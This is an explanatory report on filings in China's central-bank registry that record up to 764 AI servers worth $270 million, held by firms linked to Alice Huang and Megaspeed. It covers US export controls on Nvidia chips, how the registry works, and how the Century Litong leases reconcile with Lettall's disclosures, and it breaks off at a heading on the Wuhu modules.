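# The $270 million in AI servers recorded in China by firms tied to Alice Huang

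## Alice Huang, Megaspeed and the US limits on Nvidia chips

On 25 November 2026 the news agency Reuters reported that Chinese companies connected to the family and associates of Alice Huang had raised financing against up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, worth $270 million in total. Huang is a Chinese businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of processors from the US chipmaker Nvidia. An AI server is a computer built for artificial intelligence work, usually with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation. Reuters found the machines in filings at a registry of the Chinese central bank, which tracks equipment that companies use to secure loans and other financing. AsiaOne ran the report in Singapore under the headline *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show*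 (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars. "Listed" here means recorded in the registry, not offered for sale.

US authorities had meanwhile been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia technology. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Reuters did not claim that the servers in the registry contained the chips under investigation. The filings do not establish that the servers contained chips barred from export to China, and they do not show how or when the equipment got there. Whether other evidence can answer these questions depends partly on the company's history and partly on the export rules, which changed repeatedly between 2022 and 2026.

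### Alice Huang and her company

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident. In mid-2025 she was chief executive and chairperson of Megaspeed International Pte Ltd and one of its key controllers, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The company provides computing infrastructure in data centres across South-East Asia, mainly for developing and running AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). The industry calls such a business a neocloud. It fills data centres with servers and sells access to them, so a customer in one country can use chips located in another.

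Bloomberg, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), says Megaspeed was founded in 2023, received a sought-after endorsement from Nvidia within four days, and later became the chipmaker's biggest customer in South-East Asia. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), begins slightly earlier, when Megaspeed was an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business. Within three years, CNN says, it was one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced US semiconductors. Both accounts could be correct if an existing company changed its name and line of work in 2023. The US Commerce Department has since put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the register of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. The listing gives "7Road International" as an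 alias of the Singapore and Thai companies, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes, which suggests that the original parent was 7Road, a Chinese game company.

A dormant gaming subsidiary's growth into a giant chip buyer raises suspicion, but it is weak evidence on its own because demand for AI computing also took off everywhere in 2023.

Megaspeed says that Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has had no role since. In the same statement, the company described its business as lawful and said that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations against it (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Nvidia says that it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Singapore's account leaves little doubt that Huang was in charge before she left, so whatever Megaspeed bought or shipped before that date was under her leadership. Police there interviewed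 her on 24 June 2025 as part of an inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by her in that matter, but they gave her a stern warning over information that played down her role at Megaspeed and that they assessed she knew to be inaccurate. US officials also suspect her of spying for China. Beijing denies it, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

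Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, admitted an affair with her and resigned. *Jensen Huang returns as NVIDIA CEO after 11 days* (GadgetBond, 2026) dates his resignation to 12 November 2026. The episode increased scrutiny of Nvidia's business links to China. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him 11 days later. The board said that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no risk to national security.

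### What AI servers are for and what the United States restricts

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers over and over. GPUs suit the task because each one does thousands of simple calculations at once. A single server is far too small to train a leading model, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them, and how fast the chips exchange data then matters almost as much as how fast they calculate. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, from its Hopper generation, were the global standard for training the most advanced models until the company released faster ones, according to a New York Times investigation published in Singapore by The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The faster chips belong to the Blackwell generation. A company that wants to train competitive models has to own or rent machines of this class.

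Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep the most powerful of these chips out of China. Under these rules, a seller needs a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles the applications. For the most powerful chips it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses a licence unless persuaded otherwise. The restriction is therefore legally a licence requirement, although the press calls it a ban.

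Nvidia has long disliked the policy. Jensen Huang objects that the controls encourage China to develop its own alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). The government has answered that the United States needs to keep its lead in AI, but it has since moved some way towards Nvidia's view. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended licensed sales of the H200, saying they would strengthen American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*).

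The controls depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips go. A company with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence for these chips even if it installs them elsewhere. This requirement dates from November 2023, and the bureau restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company with a Chinese past, so whether it needed a licence depends on who owns it. If its ultimate parent were in China, Nvidia chips sold to it after November 2023 would have needed a licence even if they never left Malaysia. If not, sales to Singapore or Malaysia generally needed none. A rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

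### When Nvidia could sell each chip to China

Nvidia has repeatedly responded to US export limits by designing chips that fall just under them. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the H100 to China, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department made this a general rule. The rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which kept the same arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly.

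In October 2023 the department replaced its test of link speed with limits based on processing power and processing power relative to chip size. The new limits covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power but kept very fast memory, which is useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. In August 2025 the government began granting H20 licences.

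| Chip | Sale to China without a licence | Licence needed since | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until August 2022 | August 2022 (general rule October 2022) | Licence still needed |
| H100 | None; the control came before general release | August 2022 (general rule October 2022) | Licence still needed |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | October 2023 | Licence still needed |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | October 2023 | Licence still needed |
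| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | April 2025 | Licences for certain customers since August 2025 |
| H200 | None | Its release, under the October 2023 rule | Case-by-case review since 15 January 2026; licences for small amounts since February 2026 |
| Blackwell (B200, GB300 and others) | None | October 2023, before release | Presumption of denial |

The H200 is the chip whose export status changed most recently. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of it to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads and writes its own memory) below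 6,500 gigabytes a second.

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The H200 does a little under 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. Its memory moves about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it is under both limits. A Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits, with a score of about 36,000 and memory that moves about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

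Meeting the limits only qualifies an application for review. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for the same product and that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods before export. Nvidia received licences for small quantities from February 2026, but by that spring it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

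Press accounts, including the New York Times's, usually summarize the rules as allowing the H200 to go to China but not the H100. That seems right in practice, but the text of the rule is slightly looser. It covers the H200 and less advanced chips on sale in the United States. The H100 has the same processing power as the H200 but slower memory, so an exporter could at least apply to export it.

Another restriction in the same rule matters more for a case like Megaspeed's, since the gentler review applies only to exports from the United States to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for chips already abroad that go on to China from a third country, and for transfers between users inside China. An H200 server that reached Shanghai through Malaysia therefore does not qualify for the gentler review, whatever year it was shipped. The change also did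 not legalise unlicensed shipments made before January 2026.

### Diversion, and what a chip in China proves

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a country or user for which their export was not authorised. Singapore's police have been examining a route that shows how this could happen. Companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared. Each leg of such a journey can look ordinary by itself. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the police needed information from the countries where the servers started and ended up to check the last leg.

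According to Fortune, Nvidia told investors in 2025 that products booked to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere", and that US-based customers accounted for 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre revenue it billed there in the latest quarter. This is a normal way for multinational companies to buy, but it means that a large Singapore sales figure doesn't show how many chips are in Singapore or how many have gone missing from there.

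Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in a third country. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to control this remote access more like physical shipments. Remote rental may well explain some of the suspicion around data centres in South-East Asia, but it cannot explain the servers in the Reuters filings, many of which are listed in the registry as being in Shanghai.

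A chip in a Shanghai server that US rules restrict may have arrived before the restriction applied. US rules allowed A800s into China in the summer of 2023 and H20s in 2024. An early arrival date almost certainly can't explain an H100 or a Blackwell chip, because Nvidia could never freely sell either in China. Unless a licence for such a chip turns up, somebody very probably broke US export rules.

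Finding out who broke the rules is harder. The Straits Times explains that servers often pass through middlemen and distributors before they reach a user. The breach could have happened at any of those sales. The manufacturer may have known where the server was going, or a distributor may have lied to the manufacturer. A buyer in Malaysia may have bought the server in good faith and resold it later. The Chinese company that now runs it may have bought it from a dealer in China, but that sale can also be a breach, because the US rules cover a change of user within the country.

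What each party knew also matters. In an opening statement for an interview with US lawmakers on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. That could be true even if many diverted chips are running there. Whether Nvidia looked hard enough is a separate question. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are investigating false declarations, and a shipment could break American rules without giving them a case.

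Contracts, export declarations and shipping records for each leg of the servers' journey would show where any breach occurred. The filings that Reuters read cover the end of that journey, when a company in China already has use of the servers and is raising money against them.

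## How leased and pledged servers are recorded with China's central bank

When a leasing company or bank in China finances a batch of servers, it normally records its claim in a public database of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) is based on dozens of these records, which Reuters describes as coming from a central-bank "credit registry". That description fits the Unified Registration and Publicity System for Movable Property Financing, which the central bank's Credit Reference Centre runs. The centre keeps the credit records of companies and individuals in a separate system.

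### The law behind the registry

Chinese law lets a company borrow against equipment while still using it, and lets a leasing company own equipment that someone else holds. An outsider cannot detect either claim by inspecting the equipment. The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in force since 1 January 2021, therefore makes the strength of such a claim depend on registration.

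The State Council (2020), China's cabinet, moved most of these claims into one national system, effective the same day. Until then, the market regulator had registered mortgages over equipment. *New system to improve SME lending* (Chen, 2021) reports that the national system followed pilots in Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing and Guangzhou, and was meant to help smaller firms borrow.

The People's Bank of China's *Measures for the Unified Registration of Movable Property and Rights Guarantees* (2021), which took effect in February 2022, set out the detailed procedure. They cover mortgages of production equipment, finance leases and claims on assets such as unpaid customer bills. In a finance lease, a leasing company owns the equipment and the user pays for it in instalments, usually acquiring it at the end.

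### Who files, and what goes in

The leasing company or lender, as the creditor, makes the filing. Under the central bank's measures, it must first agree on the contents with the debtor, the company leasing the equipment or borrowing against it. The creditor then fills in an online form, and the filing takes effect on submission, according to *Common Questions on Unified Registration*, a guide from a branch of the People's Bank of China. The system records the time, assigns a number and issues a certificate, along with a code that the creditor needs for any later change.

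A filing must include the names and identifying details of both parties, a description of the property and the length of the registration. The description can be general if it reasonably identifies the property. The parties may add the size of the debt or a ban on reselling the equipment. The measures do not specifically require a filing to state a server's value, location or chips, so these details appear only if the parties chose to include them.

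Anyone who opens an account can search the registry, but only by the debtor's registered name or, for an individual, by identity number. The rules provide no way to search for every filing that mentions Nvidia or every server at a particular address, so a reporter has to suspect a company before finding its filings. For a group of connected companies, the total could easily be too low, because it leaves out affiliates that nobody thought to search for and anything the group bought with its own cash.

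A registration lasts between one month and 30 years. The creditor should match the term to the length of the debt and may extend it any number of times. If the details change or turn out to be wrong, the creditor has to amend the filing. Adding equipment later counts as a new registration. Extensions and amendments need the debtor's agreement. A debtor who thinks a filing is wrong can ask the creditor to correct it and, if the creditor refuses, can enter an objection. The centre removes the objection unless the debtor starts a lawsuit or arbitration and uploads proof within 30 days.

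Once the debt is paid, the creditor has ten working days to cancel the filing. Cancelled and expired filings drop out of public searches, although the centre keeps them offline for another 15 years. A filing from 2024 that still comes up in a search in late 2026 therefore suggests that the financing is still running or the creditor has been slow to cancel. A researcher who finds no filing learns much less, because the company may have paid off the debt or never borrowed.

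### Who checks the description

Nobody at the registry inspects the servers or otherwise checks that the description is true. The State Council bars the centre from approving filings in advance and makes the parties responsible for the truth, completeness and legality of what they enter. The branch guide mentions only a check of form, presumably that the required fields are complete.

Under the measures, the creditor must verify that the collateral is real and search for earlier claims before it lends. The creditor bears the consequences if the description is too vague to identify the property, and anyone who harms others by supplying false material is liable. Under the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission and People's Bank of China's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Sound Development of Movable Property and Rights Financing*, banks should also check valuations against purchase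 contracts, invoices, customs declarations, inspection certificates and market prices.

So creditors have good reason to be accurate about whether the machines exist, what they would sell for and who else has a claim on them, because these affect repayment. They have much less reason to put the exact chip model in a public database.

### Why a leasing company registers servers it already owns

Suppose a leasing company buys 100 servers and has the supplier deliver them to a cloud company's data centre. The cloud company pays rent on them, but any visitor would assume it owns them. If it ran short of money, it could offer them to a bank as collateral or sell them to a dealer.

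Under Article 745 of the Civil Code, a leasing company that has not registered its ownership cannot assert it against a third party who acted in good faith, roughly one who neither knew of the lease nor should have known. The leasing company could then lose its servers to an innocent buyer, or find a bank's claim ranking ahead of its own. Registration largely prevents this. A bank considering a loan searches for the cloud company by name, finds the lease, and either refuses or lends knowing that the leasing company comes first. If the bank skips the search, it will struggle to plead good faith, because the central bank, in its measures, told it to search.

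Lenders are in much the same position. Under Article 403, a mortgage over equipment binds the two parties as soon as their contract takes effect, but unless it is registered, it cannot be enforced against a third party acting in good faith. Article 414 ranks competing registered claims by the order of registration. A creditor that delays registering risks ranking behind others, so the filing date is usually a fair guide to the date of the financing.

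Filings in the finance registry are meant to tell outsiders about the equipment, so the registry is an unlikely place to find secrets. Because the creditor insists on the filing for its own protection, however, a debtor's appearance there is not evidence that the debtor has nothing to hide.

### Direct lease, sale and leaseback, and loan against collateral

Filings can reflect three quite different transactions, and they differ in what they imply about when the user got the machines.

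| Arrangement | How it works | Owner during the financing | When the user obtained the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lease | The leasing company buys servers from a supplier for the user | Leasing company | Probably around the start of the lease |
| Sale and leaseback | The user sells servers it already has to the leasing company and rents them back | Leasing company | Before the deal, perhaps by years |
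| Loan against collateral | The user borrows and gives the lender a claim on its servers | User | Usually before the loan |

Sharetronic Data, a Shenzhen-listed company that makes storage devices and rents out computing power, disclosed both kinds of lease in its *Progress Announcement on the Company's Finance Leasing Business* (2026), dated 28 April. The direct lease is for 298 million yuan over three months, and the leaseback is for 150 million yuan over two years. The announcement describes the equipment in both leases only as "servers". In the leaseback, the leasing company gives no warranty of the machines' condition, on the ground that Sharetronic has held and used them all along.

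Sharetronic also mortgaged the directly leased servers to the lessor, presumably to give the lessor a second basis for its claim. This arrangement can produce two filings for the same servers, one for the lease and one for the mortgage, so adding up filings can count servers twice.

Under Chinese law, a borrower that uses its servers as collateral but keeps running them has mortgaged them, though the press tends to write that it "pledged" them. The Civil Code also allows a company to mortgage equipment it will acquire in the future, so a loan filing shows that the borrower already had the servers only if the description identifies particular machines.

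These distinctions matter most for chips whose export status changed. A leaseback signed in December 2024 could cover A800 servers that reached China lawfully in the summer of 2023. A direct lease signed the same month is less likely to cover such servers, because the user was probably getting the machines for the first time. It is still possible, since the supplier may have had them in a Chinese warehouse for a year or more.

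Reuters describes the 2024 deals of Century Litong, the server-rental company at the centre of its report, as leasing arrangements, and another company's April 2026 deal as a loan against collateral. It says such arrangements let businesses obtain expensive computers without paying the full price upfront. That sounds more like direct leasing than leaseback, but Reuters does not specify which form each lease took.

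### Sharetronic's 5.72 billion yuan lease

In November 2026 Sharetronic announced a much larger direct lease, of servers and networking equipment worth 5.72 billion yuan (about $840 million). *5.72 Billion Yuan!*, by the journalist Huang Bowen (2026), sets out the terms. Two leasing companies, one a subsidiary of ICBC Financial Leasing and the other of Huarong Financial Leasing, each pay half the price of the equipment. Sharetronic pays them rent for 66 months, starting from their first payment. As further security, it has pledged money that its customers owe it.

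When Sharetronic has paid everything it owes, it can buy the equipment for 2 yuan, one yuan to each owner. At that price, the leasing companies clearly do not expect to get the servers back. In substance, they are making a loan and own the servers as security. Repaying the 5.72 billion yuan would average about 87 million yuan a month before interest. Sharetronic has not disclosed the interest rate or the total rent.

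In the finance registry, a lease like this would normally appear with the two subsidiaries as creditors, Sharetronic as debtor, some description of the equipment and a term of at least five and a half years. Large leasing companies commonly set up small subsidiaries to hold the assets of particular deals, and Sharetronic told its investors about the arrangement. Without that context, the filing might well look suspicious, because each subsidiary has a number in its name and a registered capital of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), yet together they own equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

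The owner of leased property can also change while the user stays the same. According to Sharetronic's notice of 9 July 2026, ICBC Financial Leasing transferred ownership of the property in an existing 500 million yuan leaseback with Sharetronic to one of the two subsidiaries that later took part in the November lease. The notice does not describe the property. Sharetronic's rights and obligations stayed the same, apart from whom it had to pay.

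Companies that rent out computing power lease equipment because they have to pay for chips and data-centre space at the start, but earn the money back in monthly fees. Ordinary bank credit often doesn't suit them, because Chinese banks have traditionally lent against collateral such as real estate, which many AI companies lack (An, 2026, *Guangdong Launches ‘Token Loan’ to Finance China’s Booming Computing-Power Sector*). Bank of China's new loan for such firms, which takes their computing activity into account, is capped at 30 million yuan. In March 2026, Sharetronic's *Announcement on Applying for Credit and Conducting Finance Leasing* (2026) proposed a ceiling of 80 billion yuan for direct leases and leasebacks.

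Many companies besides Sharetronic use this kind of financing. Huang Bowen lists three direct leases of high-performance servers that another listed company, Saiyi, disclosed in September 2026, the largest for 4.2 billion yuan. Cailian Press's *Demand for Computing-Power Leasing Continues* (2026) reports that the president of ICBC Financial Leasing had put China's computing-power leasing business at 400 billion yuan by the end of 2024. It also reports that CDB Leasing, whose older business was in aircraft, ships, and wind and solar equipment, announced a purchase of Chinese-made AI servers for 9.676 billion yuan in November 2026. That purchase is perhaps the best evidence that the financing is innocent in itself, since a company probably wouldn't need a lease to disguise the origin of Chinese-made servers.

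Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of invoices from May and June 2025. According to the invoices, Sharetronic sold about 300 servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. Most were a Super Micro model built for the H100 or H200, and the rest were a Dell model that takes several kinds of chip. All of these chips were under US export controls at the time. Sharetronic told Bloomberg that its servers came from legal and compliant channels but would not name the source. Dell found no record of the alleged sales. Tom's Hardware concludes that the invoices are not definitive proof of a breach.

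Those invoices are more than a year older than the 5.72 billion yuan lease, and nothing in the lease's published terms connects the two. Sharetronic's notice of 18 November 2026 concerns another deal, a computing contract worth up to 37.49 billion yuan. The company says all the servers for that contract are compliant and traceable. The suspicion about Sharetronic came from server models named on invoices, not from its use of leases.

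### What a filing can and cannot prove

A filing proves that a named creditor registered a claim against a named debtor on a recorded date, over the equipment the creditor described. The creditor must agree on the contents with the debtor before filing, so the filing is also fair evidence that the debtor accepted the description. It does not prove that the claim is valid, which a court would have to decide.

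A filing cannot prove that the servers are, or ever were, at the address given. The parties supply the address themselves, and the servers can be moved afterwards. The servers may not even exist, a possibility the Civil Code addresses in Article 737, which voids a finance lease over invented equipment. But a large leasing company that puts up hundreds of millions of yuan will probably have inspected the equipment. A filing is therefore reasonable evidence that the servers exist, and weaker evidence of where they are now.

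A filing also cannot establish which chip model a server contains. According to Tom's Hardware, Sharetronic submitted redacted invoices to a credit agency when it offered servers as collateral, and most of the documents described the servers only in generic terms. Bloomberg found specific models on two of the documents. A filing that includes a model name, a performance figure or serial numbers can support a much stronger inference about the chips, but the parties supply this information and nobody at the registry has checked it against the hardware.

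A filing does not have to state where the servers came from or when they entered China. A bank that followed the regulators' guidance may have a customs declaration in its files with both details, but the measures do not require the bank to upload it. The filing date gives only the latest date the servers could have arrived, and only if they were in China when the creditor filed.

Finally, a filing does not identify the end user. The debtor may be a company that rents computing power to customers, who decide how to use the chips.

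## What the filings list, with dates and values

Reuters detailed the financing of two companies. Century Litong, a preferred cloud partner of Nvidia, leased up to 512 servers in 2024. Wuhu Century Longteng, which has a data centre project in the inland city of Wuhu, borrowed against 252 computing modules in 2026. The filings also cover $31 million of networking equipment, which is not part of the $270 million.

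| Date | Lessee or borrower | Financier | Equipment | Value | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2024 | Century Litong | Five leases; Reuters names only AVIC's arm | Up to 512 servers | 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million), declared value | Four of the five at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing centre, Shanghai |
| Not stated; apparently one of the five leases | Century Litong | Not stated | 128 servers with 1,024 GPUs | Up to $450,000 each, so up to $57.6 million | Same Shanghai centre |
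| Not stated; apparently one of the five leases | Century Litong | An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group | 128 servers | $57 million | Not stated |
| Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | More than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards and 730 BlueField-3 units | Not stated separately | Same Shanghai centre |
| April 2026 | Wuhu Century Longteng | Ping An Bank | 252 modules | $70 million loan | Not stated |

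The first row probably already includes the two 128-server deals, so adding their values to it would count them twice. ConnectX-7 is an Nvidia card that connects a server to a fast network, and BlueField-3 is a similar device with processors of its own. Reuters does not say whether this inventory accounts for all $31 million of networking equipment.

### How the $270 million adds up

Reuters does not show how it reached its total, but the published figures add up to it exactly. The 512 servers and 252 modules make 764, and $200 million and $70 million make $270 million. This suggests that Reuters added these figures. If so, the total covers just six transactions, five of them by Century Litong.

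The headline figure of $270 million combines a declared value with a reported loan amount. In the filings, the parties valued the servers at $200 million. Reuters and China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) both describe the $70 million as the size of a loan. Banks usually lend less than their collateral is worth, so the modules may well be worth more than $70 million. The filing may also give $70 million as the value of the modules, which the news reports then conflated with the size of the loan.

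The unit values are therefore hard to compare. Century Litong's servers average about $390,000 each ($200 million divided by 512), and the Wuhu modules about $278,000 ($70 million divided by 252). On these figures, a module is worth 29 per cent less than a server. But if Ping An Bank lent about 71 per cent of what the modules were worth, each would be worth as much as the average server. Reuters does not say what a module is, so the price gap is poor evidence that the Wuhu equipment is less powerful.

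The dollar values also depend on the exchange rate. Reuters converted 1.42 billion yuan to $200 million, which implies 7.1 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in 2024, when Century Litong signed the leases. AsiaOne converted the same sum to S$275 million and the $270 million total to S$349 million, which together imply about 6.67 yuan to the dollar in November 2026. At that rate, the leased servers come to $213 million, or about $416,000 each, and the total rises to about $283 million. The 2024 rate gives a figure closer to what the servers cost in dollars at the time, while the 2026 rate gives the current dollar value of the same number of yuan. Neither gives the servers' current market value, which has probably changed since 2024 for reasons unrelated to currency.

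China Money Network cautions that the values describe property covered by financing and do not necessarily represent new spending or separate purchases. A company could, for example, refinance servers it had bought years earlier. That caution is reasonable for the Wuhu loan, about which little else is public. Much better information is available on Century Litong, because its parent company has had to explain the leases to a stock exchange.

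### What Century Litong's parent disclosed

Century Litong belongs to Lettall Electronic, a Shanghai-listed company that mainly makes metal parts for televisions. Lettall began renting out computing power in 2023. The new business grew so quickly that the Shanghai Stock Exchange questioned the company about its accounts in May 2025. Lettall's *Reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's Inquiry on the 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Century Litong's ten largest suppliers in 2024, six of which leased it servers.

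| Lessor | Lease signed | Servers delivered | Amount before tax (million yuan) | Amount with 13% tax (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanman Equipment Leasing | April 2024 | May 2024 | 360.9 | 407.8 |
| Suyin Financial Leasing | June 2024 | May 2024 | 361.8 | 408.9 |
| Jiangnan Financial Leasing | July 2024 | June 2024 | 164.0 | 185.4 |
| Hangjin Cloud | November 2024 | September 2024 | 305.8 | 345.6 |
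| Chongqing Xinyu Financial Leasing | November 2024 | September 2024 | 299.8 | 338.8 |
| Bangyin Financial Leasing | December 2024 | September 2024 | 150.0 | 169.5 |

The last column is a calculation based on the Chongqing Xinyu lease. Lettall said in a notice of 26 November 2024 that it had guaranteed 338.83 million yuan for that 36-month lease. That is exactly 13 per cent more than the amount in the reply, and 13 per cent is China's standard rate of value-added tax. Since the guarantee covers the rent, the amounts in the reply are probably total rents before tax, which would include interest.

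Reuters counted five leases and reported that Lettall guaranteed Century Litong's leases with financial institutions. Those guarantees probably did not cover the Hangjin Cloud lease. On 26 November 2024, Lettall's guarantees totalled 1,340.09 million yuan, all for Century Litong. The other four leases, with Lanman, Suyin, Jiangnan and Chongqing Xinyu, add up to almost the same amount, 1,340.9 million yuan with tax. Hangjin Cloud is a subsidiary of a listed technology company and may have arranged an ordinary rental that nobody needed to register as financing.

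With the Bangyin lease added, the five come to about 1.51 billion yuan, 6 per cent more than the 1.42 billion that Reuters found. Interest could account for the difference. Total interest of 6 per cent on a three-year lease repaid in equal instalments works out to about 4 per cent a year, which is plausible for a borrower with a listed company's guarantee. The dates also fit. In an April 2024 notice, Lettall reported zero guarantees for Century Litong, and Reuters' first lease dates from May. Lettall signed with Lanman in April, but the lease term began in May, so a filing in May would make sense.

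The leases in Lettall's reply match those Reuters reported fairly well in number, timing and total value. This doesn't prove they are the same five leases, because AVIC is the only lessor Reuters has named. But the reply is good evidence that the servers exist and that Century Litong received them, which the registry alone cannot show, because Lettall's directors are legally responsible for the reply's accuracy and the company wrote it more than a year before Reuters published anything.

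### How and when the servers arrived

The leases were direct leases, according to Lettall's description. Century Litong first paid a deposit, usually 30 to 50 per cent of the price, to a supplier that the reply calls only "Company Six". When the servers arrived, Century Litong bought some with its own money and brought in leasing companies to pay for the others. Each leasing company signed a purchase contract with Century Litong and Company Six, bought the servers from Company Six, and leased them to Century Litong, which could buy them cheaply at the end of the lease.

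This left Company Six holding both Century Litong's deposits and the leasing companies' payments. In late 2024 it returned 447 million yuan to Century Litong, which used the money to repay loans and buy more equipment. The stock exchange had asked whether prepayments like these were ending up with Lettall's controlling shareholder. Lettall said it had traced Company Six's payments and that the money had gone to buy servers.

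So the leases did pay for equipment that was new to Century Litong, and China Money Network's caution about old purchases mostly does not apply to these 512 servers. The servers were only part of the company's equipment. Lettall put the total cost of the equipment behind its computing rentals at 2.557 billion yuan, including tax, by the end of 2024. The leases in the Reuters report cover about 56 per cent of that.

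Five of the six leases in Lettall's table were signed one to three months after the servers arrived. Lettall says it installed and tested the equipment before signing. A filing from December 2024 may therefore concern servers that had been running since September. If the leases match, all of the servers in the Reuters report reached Century Litong between May and September 2024. By then, the H20 was the only chip Nvidia had designed for China that could still go there without a licence.

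The servers may have been imported before the delivery date, since Company Six could have bought them from a warehouse in China. Company Six was only registered on 28 December 2023, so it could hardly have imported A800s or H800s itself before the October 2023 rule. If the servers held those chips and entered China lawfully, somebody else must have brought them in. Lettall does not name Company Six's own suppliers.

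The lease terms also explain why filings from 2024 were still visible to Reuters in late 2026. Lettall's deposit with Lanman is tied to a lease that runs until July 2027, and its deposits with Jiangnan and Chongqing Xinyu are tied to leases that end in November 2027 and January 2028. The debt has been shrinking. In an April 2025 notice, Lettall put the outstanding balance of its guarantees for Century Litong at 990 million yuan. The $200 million is the value the parties gave for the servers when they registered the leases, not the amount Century Litong still owes.

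### Whether the two 128-server deals overlap

Reuters describes one deal for 128 servers valued at up to $450,000 each, or up to $57.6 million in total, and another for 128 servers worth $57 million, or about $445,000 each. The deals are so similar that they could be two filings about the same machines. That could happen if the lessor also took a mortgage over the servers, as Sharetronic's did, or if one financier took over another's lease. If Reuters had counted one batch twice, its headline totals would be too high by 128 servers and $57 million, about a fifth of the reported value.

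Lettall's table makes this unlikely. Lanman and Suyin each leased servers to Century Litong in the spring of 2024, and the amounts differ by less than 1 million yuan. With about 6 per cent taken off for interest, each batch would be worth around 385 million yuan. That is $54 million at the 2024 exchange rate or $58 million at the 2026 rate, close to both figures in the Reuters report. The simplest explanation is that Century Litong ordered two identical batches and financed them through different companies.

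One of the two lessors would then have to be the arm of AVIC. Lettall does not say who owns either one. Lanman seems more likely, though this is a guess. It was founded in 2021 with registered capital of 100 million yuan, making it small enough to be a large group's asset-holding subsidiary.

The other three leases would cover the remaining 256 servers. Chongqing Xinyu's lease is almost exactly twice the size of Bangyin's, so they could be for 128 and 64 servers at the same price, with another 64 from Jiangnan. Lettall does not publish the quantities. On Reuters' figures, the remaining servers were cheaper, at about $334,000 each if all the dollar values use the 2024 exchange rate, or nearer $383,000 if Reuters converted the two 128-server deals at the 2026 rate. Either way, prices varied around the $390,000 average, so the 512 servers may not all have been the same model.

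Reuters does not explain why it wrote "up to" 512 servers and "up to" 764 machines in total. The likely reason is that filings can overlap, which outsiders can't fully rule out without serial numbers for every batch. Some leases may also set a maximum number of servers. The 764 figure is the maximum for the filings Reuters counted, but the companies may have more servers because the registry doesn't include those bought without financing.

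### The Wuhu modules

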